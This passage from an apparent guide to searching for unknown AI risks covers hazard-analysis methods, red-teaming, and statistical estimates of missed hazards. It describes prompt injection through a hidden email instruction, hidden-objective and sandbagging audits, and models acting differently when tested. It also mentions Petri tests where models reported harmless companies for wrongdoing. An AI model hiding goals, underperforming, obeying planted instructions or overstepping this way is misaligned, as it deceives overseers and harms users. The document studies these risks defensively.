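System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) turns this idea into a search. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) is one of several recent papers that describe the method, which has four steps:

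1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could cause them.
2. Draw the controllers, their commands and the feedback they receive.
3. For each command, work out when it would be unsafe. The controller might fail to give it, give it in the wrong circumstances, give it at the wrong time, or stop or continue it for the wrong length of time.
4. Describe scenarios that could lead to each unsafe command.

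The furniture maker's diagram would include the agent, the purchasing manager and a warehouse supervisor who can order urgent supplies by phone. Suppose the supervisor orders glue one afternoon. The stock record will not change until the glue arrives, so the agent orders more that night. Both acted correctly on the information they had. The diagram would also show that the manager's only feedback about a large order is the agent's summary. If the summary is accurate but leaves out a six-week delivery time, the manager may approve an order that halts production. Finally, the team might notice that nobody can stop the agent between midnight and seven.

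Thomas (2018) presents a blind test of STPA on the control system for a steam-driven pump that supplies water to a nuclear reactor. The system had already caused trouble in operation without any component failing, and the analysis identified the problem. Its results included a command to open a valve further when the turbine was already running too fast, with one possible cause being an enabling signal that reached the controller at the wrong time. This is encouraging, but it is a single case. An STPA also produces many scenarios, and a long list is more likely to contain any particular fault.

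Teikari (2014) reviewed fault trees, FMEA, HAZOP and STPA for use in nuclear control systems, and reports that STPA had found faults in some systems that the older methods had ignored. The *STPA Primer* makes the much stronger claim that the causes STPA identifies are a superset of those from other techniques. This may be true of the kinds of cause STPA can cover, but it is hard to believe of any actual analysis, because the result depends on what the team includes in its diagram. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that experts' subjective opinions can make STPA results inconsistent or biased. If the furniture maker's team leaves out the sellers' agents because the company does not control them, it will probably miss the bargaining problem.

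Researchers have started to adapt STPA to AI. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) gives a guideline for doing so and concludes that the method can reveal sources of harm in both the development and operation of AI systems. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to software that uses a language model to perform hazard analysis. The hazards it lists include an unlogged call to the model, a report emailed before its errors are resolved, and a doctored system description that steers the analysis. A company that uses a language model to look for risks should include that model in its STPA diagram.

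The next table sets out where each method is strongest for the purchasing agent.

| Method | Starting point | A hazard it brings out | A hazard the team could easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | Parameters of the process | Boxes of screws instead of single screws | A hidden instruction in an email |
| SWIFT | "What if" questions | A hidden instruction in an email | Duplicate orders by two people or programs acting correctly |
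| Fishbone diagram | A chosen harm | Poor bargaining against a copy of the same model | Any harm that nobody chose |
| STPA | Controllers, commands and feedback | Duplicate orders, and a summary that omits the delivery time | Trouble from agents outside the diagram |

### Do separate teams find the same risks?

Hospital studies have found large differences between real searches, although an invented example can make the methods look more distinct than they are. In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (2014), Potts, Anderson and colleagues studied a London service where pharmacists manage patients taking the blood thinner warfarin. Two groups of five staff, matched by profession, examined the same process on the same day. One group used SWIFT for two hours, and the other used a healthcare version of FMEA for six hours.

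The SWIFT group listed 61 risks and the FMEA group listed 72. Only 17 of the SWIFT risks had a full match on the FMEA list, and 33 had no match at all. The lists also differed on serious risks. The FMEA group gave its highest rating to 12 risks that it wanted to analyse further. None of the 12 had a full match on the SWIFT list, and seven had no match at all, including the risk of recording the wrong dose.

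The two groups differed in their members and their time as well as their method, so we cannot attribute the difference in their results to method alone. *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012) describes an earlier study in which two teams used FMEA on the same process, the use of two antibiotics in hospital. Each team found about 50 ways the process could fail, but only 17 were common to both, and the teams did not agree on the five most important. Different people therefore seem to get very different results even when they use the same method.

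*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) then compared the antibiotic teams' work with three years of incident reports. The teams had identified the type of failure in 13 of the 22 relevant incidents. Seven of the other nine were doses that patients never received, the most commonly reported failure. A HAZOP team would have had to consider "no dose" almost at once. Anyone who read the incident reports first would also have found this failure, so it was an overlooked risk and not an unknown unknown.

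In the warfarin study, both groups missed some risks that people elsewhere in the service knew about. Earlier investigations had identified communication with family doctors and other services as a major problem, but both lists largely omitted it. Neither group mentioned hygiene or the safe handling of needles, although the clinic takes blood samples. Potts and colleagues attribute much of this to the diagram both groups worked from, which covered only the steps under the service's own control, while the most serious risks arose when patients moved between organisations. Even so, nine of the ten participants thought their workshop had identified the most serious hazards.

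The furniture maker could make the same mistake by ending its diagram at its own email server. Potts and colleagues recommend that teams record issues outside the scope and regularly review whether the scope should change. If the furniture maker at least noted sellers' agents as a possible issue, a later reviewer could find the note.

These are small studies of hospitals, not AI companies, but they suggest that a company with four weeks to search would probably find more risks with two shorter searches by separate teams than with one team using one method, especially if someone reads the incident records beforehand. Westgard quotes an estimate of 96 hours of staff time for a typical hospital FMEA. Doing that twice would be a lot of work for a furniture maker, but very little for a company that trains the most capable models.

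### Searching by capability, knowledge and affordance

Engineers developed the methods above mainly for systems with a definite purpose. Wisakanto and colleagues designed aspect-oriented hazard analysis for general-purpose AI. Instead of following a process, assessors go through the characteristics of the AI system and the parts of the world it could affect. The taxonomy divides these into four categories:

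- Capabilities are what the system can do, such as planning or negotiating.
- Domain knowledge is what it knows that could enable harm, such as human psychology or the weaknesses of computer systems.
- Affordances are the inputs, settings and surroundings that allow it to act. The purchasing agent's include its email account and its authority to spend money.
- Impact domains are where harm occurs: individuals, society or the biosphere.

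Wisakanto and colleagues derived these categories from first principles, by considering what any intelligent system needs to perceive its environment, process information and act. The taxonomy has five levels: categories, groups, aspects, clusters of hazards and individual hazards. The upper levels are meant to be comprehensive, but the individual hazards are only illustrations, and assessors must add others that suit the system they are assessing. Categories can overlap, because a strict division might hide risks that belong in more than one.

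#### Examining one aspect at a time

For each aspect, assessors perform a bottleneck analysis, in which they hold everything else fixed and imagine the aspect at the highest level plausible for this system. If the purchasing agent became as good a negotiator as any human, with the same email account and budget, it might bluff, play suppliers off against each other or promise orders that the company has no plans to place. A small supplier could hire staff to fill those orders and then go bankrupt when they don't come.

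They also consider hazards of both competence and incompetence. A competence hazard arises when the system succeeds at something people do not want, like the false promise, and an incompetence hazard arises when it fails at something they do want, like ordering the right number of screws. Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence hazards to cause the larger harms, and consider them harder to find because there may be no error to detect. HAZOP and FMEA focus more on incompetence hazards because they start from deviations and failures. The two kinds can combine. For example, a persuasive agent that does not know competition law might talk several suppliers into an illegal agreement.

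#### Looking for interactions

Some risks arise only when two aspects are combined. Because the agent can both read suppliers' emails and spend money, an attacker could hide an instruction in an email that makes the agent pay them. If the agent couldn't spend money, the instruction could do only limited damage, and if it couldn't read outside messages, the attacker would have no easy way to reach it. Assessors use a matrix to work through pairs of aspects, looking for combinations that create a new path to harm, make an existing one worse or change its nature.

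The number of combinations grows quickly. For n aspects, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 groups of three. If a taxonomy had 40 aspects, a well-funded team could get through all 780 pairs, but probably not all 9,880 groups of three. For larger groups, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest working from threats people already know or can imagine. This is sensible, but it makes the search least systematic where surprising combinations are most numerous.

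#### Tracing a path in both directions

Assessors then trace how a hazard could lead to harm. A full path has six elements. For the bargaining problem, they might be:

1. Source aspect: the agent can negotiate.
2. Hazard close to the source: it gives way to a copy of itself.
3. Intermediate step: thousands of companies accept slightly higher prices.
4. Mechanism that spreads or enlarges the risk: small losses accumulate, and agents treat last month's prices as normal.
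5. Hazard close to the harm: prices rise across whole industries.
6. Impact domain: people's economic circumstances.

Assessors can start from the agent's abilities and work forwards, or start from a harm and work backwards. Working backwards can reveal risks that working forwards missed. For example, a team that starts from rising prices might realise that sellers' agents could also learn the furniture maker's spending limit from its past orders. If the team missed this while working forwards, it should look again at what the agent reveals in its emails.

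Before moving to the next aspect, assessors write down why they think they have sampled enough hazards. The method sets no fixed number, because the right number depends on the aspect and the information available. It is designed for breadth rather than depth, on the principle that "a mediocre answer to the right question" can be more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

There is little evidence yet about how well the workbook works. It was an early version in initial user testing when Wisakanto and colleagues described it. Expert reviewers liked the tracing in both directions and the attention to competence, but the researchers left for later any studies of how many hazards assessors find.

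### Can a taxonomy from first principles cover everything?

Examining all four categories may not cover every possible harm. The argument for thinking it does is that any harm from an AI system must involve something the system can do or knows, some connection to the world, and someone or something that suffers, and the four categories include all of these.

The conclusion does not follow, because a category can include a risk that nobody on the team has thought of. For example, the bargaining problem fits under negotiation, contact with other agents and economic harm, but a team could examine all three headings without imagining two copies of a model agreeing on a bad price.

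The categories might also be less complete than they look. Suppose a supplier dismisses its sales staff because it expects AI agents to replace them, but the agents don't work. The staff have lost their jobs because of a capability that never existed. An assessor could classify this as economic harm, or stretch "capabilities" to include the ones people wrongly expect. But a category that stretches easily to fit any example is less useful for finding new risks.

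Using a taxonomy, assessors can claim, more modestly, that they examined each of 40 aspects at its highest plausible level, worked in both directions and recorded their reasons for stopping. A reader can check the log and object that "contact with other AI systems" received only ten minutes and one scenario. This record is much better than an unexplained list. But Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that assessors may fixate on the categories and examples they are given, and that their method cannot completely address unknown unknowns.

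### Testing without a list of faults

People can use all of these methods without running a model, but they often learn what a language model will do only by trying it. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls for extensive open-ended red-teaming, even after a thorough review of known risks.

One example is a model's ability to handle very long inputs. A model that can take in long documents may be able to help someone make a biological weapon using knowledge the user supplies. An assessor might have assumed that the model could help only with knowledge it gained in training. If a tester notices this gap, the assessor has to revise the account of how the harm could happen, and perhaps retest models that had seemed safe.

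#### Who tests, and what they know

Campos and colleagues want both company staff and outsiders to take part. Testers need relevant expertise, enough time, good access to the model and a systematic way to explore it. Developers should also promise not to interfere with or suppress outsiders' findings. The furniture maker might recruit an experienced buyer, a security specialist and a timber seller, who may know nothing about AI but will know how to get a good price from a careless customer.

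Testers should know what the agent can do, what tools it has and who will deal with it. If they also see the existing risk list, they may give too little thought to anything else, as people did with the shortened fault trees, but without it they may spend a week rediscovering known risks such as fake invoices. A reasonable compromise is to give the list to half the testers at the start and to the rest after their first round.

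The instructions should also let testers report unease they cannot explain. With a prompt such as "record anything that surprised you, even if you cannot say why it matters", the OpenAI testers who felt uneasy about GPT-4o would have had a place to record their doubts.

#### From a surprise to a risk scenario

Suppose the timber seller gets bored and lets a copy of the agent's own model write the replies. The agent accepts a price 4 per cent higher than the seller had managed alone. The team could handle the surprise like this:

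1. The tester saves the whole exchange, including the version of the model and its settings.
2. Another tester repeats the negotiation 20 times with human replies and 20 times with replies from the copy, keeping the goods and starting price the same.
3. If the difference persists, the team draws a fishbone diagram of possible causes. The agent might respond to polite wording, to well-organised arguments or to something specific to its own model. The testers vary one of these at a time.
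4. The team writes a scenario that leads from the behaviour to a harm and estimates how bad it would be if thousands of companies used the agent.
5. Someone enters the scenario in the risk register and takes responsibility for it.
6. The testers look for related behaviour, such as whether the agent also trusts its copy's claims about quality.

Campos and colleagues similarly recommend several stages of triage, with closer review and modelling as evidence grows that a finding is significant. They suggest fishbone diagrams for the early stages. Triage can go wrong if a reviewer judges a finding only by the harm in the test. An extra 4 per cent on one timber order is trivial, so the reviewer needs to consider the harm at scale before dismissing the finding.

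#### When to stop

A fixed budget guarantees that some searching happens, but the amount is arbitrary. Testers could instead stop once sessions no longer produce new scenarios. The amount of searching would then depend on the results, but a run of empty sessions may only show that these testers have run out of ideas. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that testers often cannot tell whether they have brought out everything a system can do.

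The two rules work better together. The furniture maker could require at least 30 sessions and then continue until ten in a row have produced nothing new. It could then bring in two people who have not seen the earlier results. If they soon find a serious new scenario, the search was not finished. If they mostly find the same risks as the first group, the overlap can help estimate how many are still undiscovered.

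### Automated testers and records of real use

Human testers can hold only so many conversations, so AI companies have begun to automate part of the search. In October 2025, Anthropic released an open-source tool called Petri. A researcher describes in ordinary language a situation to explore. An "auditor" model then holds a long conversation with the model under test, simulating users and tools as it goes, and a "judge" model scores the transcript for worrying behaviour. Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models with 111 starting instructions. Oddly, models sometimes tried to report a simulated company for wrongdoing even when its actions were harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets.

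A tool like this could run the timber negotiation thousands of times overnight, with different goods and sellers. But people still choose the starting instructions and what the judge looks for. If nobody asks the auditor to act as a copy of the agent, it may never do so. The tool is therefore better at finding variations of a known concern than at finding a new one. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which is a reason to study real use as well.

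Real conversations contain private information, so companies cannot simply let staff read them all. Anthropic described one approach, a system called Clio, in December 2024. A model summarises each conversation without identifying details, and the system groups similar summaries and describes each group. To protect people's privacy, it discards groups that are too small. Analysts then look for unexpected patterns in the descriptions. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts producing search engine spam, although the individual conversations had not looked suspicious.

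This kind of analysis suits risks made up of many small events. The company that sells the purchasing agent might notice a large group of negotiations between copies of the same model, which no single customer could see. A chatbot company might notice heavy use by lonely people. But the search starts only after people are using the system, and a rare but severe misuse could fall into one of the discarded groups.

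### Searching for a planted fault

The success of a search is hard to measure when nobody knows what there is to find. One solution is to plant a fault and see whether people find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, trained a model to pursue a hidden goal. The model learned what reward models, the automated graders used in training, tend to score highly, and it would do those things even when users would not want them.

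Four teams investigated the model for up to three days without knowing its goal. Three teams had access to the model's internal workings and training data, used both, and found the goal. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find it. Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, but the result suggests that access makes a large difference. A regulator or customer who can only talk to a model should put less trust in a search that found nothing.

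In a follow-up, Anthropic gave the same task to AI agents. A single agent identified the hidden goal in 13 per cent of attempts, and a system that combined many separate investigations identified it in 42 per cent. This fits the hospital studies, in which separate searches found different risks.

Searchers can also fail to find planted faults. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared a set of models, some of which deliberately underperformed, and another team could not reliably identify which ones. Further training often brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had deliberately underperformed.

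Success rates from experiments with planted faults are probably too optimistic for unknown unknowns. Experimenters can only plant faults they have imagined, and the searchers know there is probably something to find. In a real search, the fault may be of a kind that no experimenter would think to plant, and the testers may stop early because everything looks normal.

Planting faults is still an easy way to check a search team. Before the timber seller and the other testers begin, the furniture maker could secretly instruct the agent to favour suppliers whose names start with K. If the testers miss this, the company has good reason to distrust a clean result from them. Finding it would show only that they can detect a fault of roughly that difficulty.

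## How to estimate what the search has missed

When two groups search the same system separately, the overlap between their lists is evidence about how many hazards both missed. Biologists use this reasoning to estimate how many animals they have not caught, and software engineers have used it since the 1970s to estimate how many faults remain in a program. Other estimates start from a record of incidents, or from tests that found nothing. All these estimates are rough and rest on assumptions that often fail for AI.

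### Two teams and their overlap

Suppose two teams examine the furniture maker's purchasing agent without talking to each other. The first team finds 30 hazards and the second finds 24, and 18 hazards appear on both lists. The second team therefore found 18 of the first team's 30, or 60 per cent. If it was just as good at finding every other hazard, its own 24 are 60 per cent of the total:

estimated total = (first team's finds × second team's finds) / finds in common = 30 × 24 / 18 = 40

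Together the teams found 36 different hazards (30 + 24 − 18), so about 4 remain.

Biologists call this method capture-recapture, because they catch and mark some animals, release them, and later count the marked animals in a second catch. The formula can be biased when the numbers are small. In *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999) favour a version by Chapman that adds 1 to each count and subtracts 1 from the result. Here it gives a total of 31 × 25 / 19 − 1, or 39.8. The number of hazards left to find is still very uncertain. If the teams had shared two more hazards, the simple formula would give 2 left to find, and if they had shared two fewer, it would give 7.

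The calculation assumes that the second team is no more likely to find a hazard because the first team found it. Teams with the same training usually break this assumption. Suppose both teams took a course that taught them to look for the same things, and the overlap rises from 18 to 22. The estimated total falls to about 33, and the teams have already found 32. The company would think the search was nearly finished, even though the overlap grew only because of the shared training.

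Some hazards may be invisible to both teams. If neither team includes a lawyer, for example, both might miss 20 hazards under competition law. Those 20 would not affect either list, so the estimate would still be 40 when the true total was 60.

The estimate can also be too high. If one team concentrates on emails and the other on payments, they will find few of the same hazards, and the formula will overestimate how many remain. Counting only strict matches also raises the estimate. The two groups in the warfarin study listed 61 and 72 risks, which implies a total of about 258 if only the 17 full matches count, but about 157 if the 11 partial matches count too.

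### Results from software inspection

In a software inspection, several people read the same document separately and note its defects. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested capture-recapture on inspections by software professionals at a NASA centre, who had read eight requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects each. The researchers grouped the inspectors' results into every possible team of two to six and compared each team's estimate with the true number of defects.

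Most estimates were too low. With three inspectors, the most dependable formula typically gave an estimate 27 per cent below the true number. A few estimates from other formulas were far too high, including one at fifteen times the true number. Briand and colleagues concluded that no formula was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. They recommended a formula that allows for some defects being harder to find than others.

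A company can get four lists without hiring four teams. A workshop of five people produces five if each person writes one before the discussion starts. Even two lists are better than none. In El-Emam and Laitenberger's simulations, Chapman's formula, which uses two lists, led to better decisions about when to repeat an inspection than the usual practice of never repeating one.

Testers can also estimate how many faults they have missed by searching for faults planted on purpose. Suppose the furniture maker plants 10 faults in the agent, and testers find 8 of them along with 12 real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the testers have found 80 per cent of the real faults too, so there are 15 in total and 3 are still missing. Mills proposed this method for software in 1972. Critics objected that planted faults are much easier to find than real ones, which would make the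 estimate too low.

The company could also ask the searchers how much they think they found. Briand and colleagues mention a study in which inspectors' own estimates had a median error of zero. That is surprisingly good, but individual estimates could still have been far too high or too low. Nearly all the participants in the warfarin study were confident despite the gaps in their lists. An outsider can also check a calculation more easily than a searcher's impression of how much they found.

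### Types of incident seen only once

A company whose product is already in use may have a long record of incidents but no second list to compare it with. Suppose the supplier of the purchasing agent has sorted 200 incidents by type, and 14 of the types have occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident will be of a new type is 14 / 200, or 7 per cent. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces the method to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked on breaking the German navy's Enigma ciphers.

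The recorded incidents can be used to estimate how likely the next one is to be of a new type. If any one of the 200 incidents had been the last to arrive, it would have been of a new type only if no other incident in the record shared its type. That is true of 14 incidents. The next incident is in much the same position, so its chance of being of a new type is about 14 in 200.

*Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting, gives the mathematics. If a type has probability p, the chance that it is absent from n incidents and then occurs in the next one is p(1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that it occurs exactly once in n + 1 incidents is (n + 1) times as large. Summed over all types, this means that the expected number of types seen once, divided by n + 1, equals the chance that the next incident is of a new type. The supplier can therefore estimate that chance from the number of types seen once, without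 knowing any type's probability.

With 200 incidents, the estimate could still be well off. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which uses Good-Turing to study why models make up facts, quotes an upper bound on the error. For 200 incidents, that bound is 36 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. The actual error is usually much smaller, because the bound has to hold however common or rare the types are. But the supplier would need more than 10,000 incidents to lower the bound to 5 points.

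A related formula by the statistician Anne Chao estimates how many types remain unseen. It squares the number of types seen once and divides by twice the number seen twice. With 14 types seen once and 7 seen twice, the estimate would be 14² / (2 × 7) = 14 unseen types. *The Rest is Silence* (2025) explains that this is a minimum and that there may be many more. *Knowing when to stop* (2025) uses the same formula to judge how complete a catalogue of liturgical chants is, which is much like judging how complete a list of risks is.

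All these figures depend on what counts as a type. The supplier could reduce the 7 per cent by merging rare types into broader ones, or raise it by splitting common ones. Honest reviewers can also disagree about which type an incident belongs to. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), which reviewed more than 750 incidents, found ambiguities that make some of them hard to classify. The supplier should therefore settle its categories before counting and publish them with the result.

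### Software testing as species discovery

Fuzzing tests a program by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares this to surveying insects in a rainforest. Each input is an insect, and each path that the program can take through its code is a species.

Böhme's main example is a fuzzer testing libjpeg-turbo, a library that many browsers use to read images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had come up only once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. The fuzzer had found an estimated 78 per cent of the paths it could reach. After 24 hours the chance was below 1 in a million and the share was 98 per cent. Six more days raised the share by only about two points, and no input crashed the program.

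Without these figures, a tester might rely on the time since the last new path, which can mislead. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had gone 18 minutes without finding one. After 24 hours, new paths were much rarer, but it happened to have found one 31 seconds earlier. The furniture maker's rule of stopping after ten empty sessions has the same weakness, so its testers should also track how many scenarios have turned up in only one session.

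Later work has found errors in both directions. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, point out that a fuzzer that learns from its results becomes more likely to find a given error as it goes on, so a forecast from its early results can be too low. In the libjpeg-turbo test, a forecast made after ten minutes put the fuzzer's coverage five minutes later at 72 per cent of the program's statements, but it reached 83 per cent. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) reports that earlier methods significantly underestimated the remaining risk for this reason. People testing a chatbot would face the same problem if one of them discovered a new way round its rules and everyone then used it to find more faults.

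Discoveries that arrive together make the estimate too high. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a single run reaches a long stretch of new code. That run raises the number of code elements seen exactly once in 100 runs from 4 to 1,021, and Good-Turing then gives an impossible probability of 10.21. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one such element, which gives 3 in 100. On real programs, their method's median error was a fifth of Good-Turing's. A red team should likewise count sessions rather than faults, because one lucky session may produce ten new faults.

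The accuracy of these estimates is hard to check because nobody knows the true answer for a large program. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, note that estimates of how much code a fuzzer can reach have tended to be too low. They plan to check the estimates on artificial programs built so that the answer is known.

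### Tests that found no failure

Sometimes testing finds no failures. If each test has a chance p of failing, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 3/n, this is about 5 per cent. So after n clean tests, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Suppose reviewers find nothing unsuitable in the 400 test conversations of Slatewell, the invented test suite for homework chatbots. This is good evidence that the rate of unsuitable conversations is no higher than 3/400, or 0.75 per cent. But at that rate, a school whose pupils have 10,000 conversations a term would still see about 75 with unsuitable content.

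Even this limit applies only to failures that the test could have detected. If the reviewers notice only half of all unsuitable replies, the limit doubles to 1.5 per cent. No test conversation lasts longer than 20 minutes, so the reviewers cannot notice that a pupil no longer works independently. The test therefore gives no limit for that harm, however many clean conversations it includes.

The same problem affects tests of AI agents. InjecAgent is a benchmark of 1,054 cases in which an attacker hides an instruction in something the agent reads. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) sorted real incidents by where the trouble entered and found that the benchmark's cases fall into only three of its twelve groups. A perfect score would put an upper limit of about 0.3 per cent on the failure rate for attacks like those in the benchmark, but would give no information about the other nine groups.

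Monitoring can miss just as much. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) examined 36 public AI incidents and found that no alert fired in 19. A year without alerts is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this arithmetic to safety benchmarks. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the harm rate is below 1 per cent takes 299 prompts, none of which produces a harmful response. AdvBench, a common benchmark, has 520 prompts. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million. Kaur finds that current benchmarks are large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

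Skilled testers can do better than a fixed list of prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team would get harmful output from 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. For a harm that occurs once in 1,000 prompts, one failed attempt by this team would be as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts that produced no harmful output. But the team's success rates are hard to know. Planted faults can help to measure them, though only for faults that somebody has imagined.

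Under the rule of three, ten empty sessions also prove little. For so few sessions the exact limit is 26 per cent, so the next session could still have about a one in four chance of finding something new. The assurance is weaker still because the testers kept going until they had a run of empty sessions, and they can't tell whether that run came from bad luck or from having no faults left to find.

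### First uses in AI

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) uses capture-recapture to estimate how many AI agent actions are missing from every log. For the purchasing agent, these might be unlogged orders. In the main experiment, Theodoro briefly shut down the programs that forward log records, then compared the surviving records with the final state of the system. The estimated range contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs, or 97 per cent. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of problems with their records, and counting those as failures lowers the rate to 90 per cent.

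The method failed when the sources shared the same blind spots. Without the final state of the system, the range contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs. In a separate simulation, Theodoro made the logs a fifth more likely to lose the actions that the final state did not show. The range then contained the true number only 19 per cent of the time, yet it was barely wider than before, so a user could not have detected the problem from the estimate. People therefore have to check the method's assumptions by studying how the system works.

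Researchers have also used capture-recapture to judge how complete an AI security audit is and to count labelling errors with AI judges. Theodoro reports that the ranges in the labelling study were valid but too wide to be more useful than a simple count.

Published estimates of how many types of AI failure remain unseen are harder to find. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) proposes that, within one application, the number of named failure types grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of failures. Going from 100 failures to 1,000 would add about as many types as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet run the test needed to check this. A company with a few thousand classified failures could run it by drawing random samples of different sizes and counting the types in each.

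### Do the assumptions hold for AI?

Capture-recapture and Good-Turing both assume that the hazards stay the same during the search. This is reasonable for a printed document, but an AI product changes with every update, and people find new uses for it in between. The supplier could count only incidents from the current version, but would then have fewer to work from. New capabilities are a bigger problem. If the purchasing agent gains the power to sign contracts, none of the 200 earlier incidents will involve a contract, so the 7 per cent estimate will not account for incidents that do.

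Independent searchers are also becoming rarer, because many teams use the same AI models to help them. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), from a company that sells security software, compared an AI reviewer's findings with those of the company's own tool. The AI reviewer found every flaw that lets an attacker slip database commands into a form, but none of the flaws that let an attacker trick a user's browser into sending a request. Two teams that relied on this reviewer would probably both find the first kind and both miss the second, so their estimate of how many flaws they had missed would be too low.

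The simplest capture-recapture formula also assumes that all hazards are about equally easy to find. AI searchers can break this assumption by stopping early. If two searchers each stop after the same four obvious flaws, the formula estimates a total of four, even if there are more. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B found 94 per cent of flaws in files that contained one, but only 46 per cent in files that contained nine. Newer models may do better.

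Good-Turing doesn't need types to be equally common, but it does need the record to be a fair sample, which AI incident databases are not. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the steps before an incident reaches a database, starting with someone detecting the harm and recognising that AI caused it. A database is likely to include sudden, dramatic harm to an English-speaking consumer and miss slightly higher prices across an industry. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that these databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. A Good-Turing estimate from such a database applies to the next incident reported, which may be quite different from the next incident that happens.

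Finally, all three methods assume that nobody is working against the searchers. An attacker may try thousands of variations until one works, rather than picking inputs at random. Even if only one input in a million causes a failure, an attacker who finds it can use it every day. The model can also undermine the search if it behaves well only when it recognises a test. More tests of the same kind would then produce more clean results without adding evidence about how the model behaves outside tests.

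### Questions the estimates can and cannot answer

These methods are most useful for deciding whether to continue a search. If many scenarios have turned up only once, the furniture maker should keep searching. If almost none have, more sessions with the same testers would probably waste money, and it should bring in different people or try a different method. A low estimate doesn't mean few hazards exist. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about software, where a fuzzer cannot find bugs in code it cannot reach.

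The estimates don't show how serious the missing hazards are, because they count every hazard equally. The 4 that remain from the first example might be 4 minor delays, or one of them might bankrupt the company. Extreme value theory, which extrapolates from the largest values seen so far, can sometimes help estimate severity. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) uses it to estimate the largest difference in a program's resource use. The furniture maker could use it to estimate its largest likely overpayment, but only because it already records what it pays, so it could not do the same for a harm that nobody measures.

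These methods also cannot predict which hazards a new model will introduce. When the supplier replaces the model behind the purchasing agent, the old hazards are still worth checking for, but the furniture maker needs to run new searches before it can estimate how many hazards remain.

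## How to allow for unknown risks in an estimate or a decision

After a search, the furniture maker may have good reason to think that its list is still missing about four hazards, so the total of the listed risks will be too low. Errors in the listed risks may partly cancel out, because some estimates will be too high and others too low, but every omission lowers the total.

Nuclear engineers call this problem completeness uncertainty, meaning doubt about a risk estimate that comes from scenarios missing from the analysis.

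### What nuclear regulators do about missing scenarios

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to estimate how often a chain of failures would damage a reactor's core. The NRC report *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (NUREG-1855; Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes known gaps in such an analysis from unknown ones. A known gap might be that a plant's PRA has no model of earthquakes, or that nobody has a good method for estimating the effects of poor management. An unknown gap is a way for the plant to fail that nobody has recognised.

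The owner can close a known gap by extending the analysis, or show that the gap is too small to matter. One way to show this is a bounding analysis, which assumes the worst credible outcome. For fires in a pump room, an analyst might assume that every fire destroys all the equipment there and that the sprinklers never work. If the resulting risk is still tiny, no detailed model is needed. As a rule, each accident sequence that analysts omit should contribute less than 1 per cent of the core damage frequency for its type of hazard, and all the omitted sequences together less than 5 per cent. Without the second limit, analysts could split a large risk into many small ones and omit them all.

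An AI company could apply the same limits to the risks it excludes. It would have to replace "we consider this risk small" with a worst-case figure, which outsiders could dispute.

This does not work for unknown gaps. Drouin and colleagues write that unknown failure modes "cannot be addressed analytically". For these failure modes, the NRC relies on safety margins, several layers of protection, and monitoring after a change.

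The NRC's numerical limits are therefore only part of the decision. Under *RG 1.174, Rev. 3*, the NRC's guide to changes at licensed plants, a change counts as very small if it adds less than 1 in a million per reactor-year to the chance of core damage. The NRC will consider an increase of up to 1 in 100,000 if the plant's total is reasonably shown to be below 1 in 10,000, and would not normally consider a larger increase. *RG 1.174* describes the size of an unanalysed contribution to risk as "difficult (if not impossible)" to determine. It mentions a stricter limit as one remedy for an incomplete analysis.

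The staff examine an application more closely when its result is nearer the limit. They would generally not audit the probabilistic risk assessment if the result is about a tenth of the limit or less. If the result is close to the limit, they would probably audit the assessment and expect extra protective measures. The gap between the result and the limit also allows for missing scenarios. A plant whose estimated risk is a tenth of the limit would still meet the limit if the missing scenarios carried nine times the risk of all the listed ones combined.

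### A fault that nobody had listed

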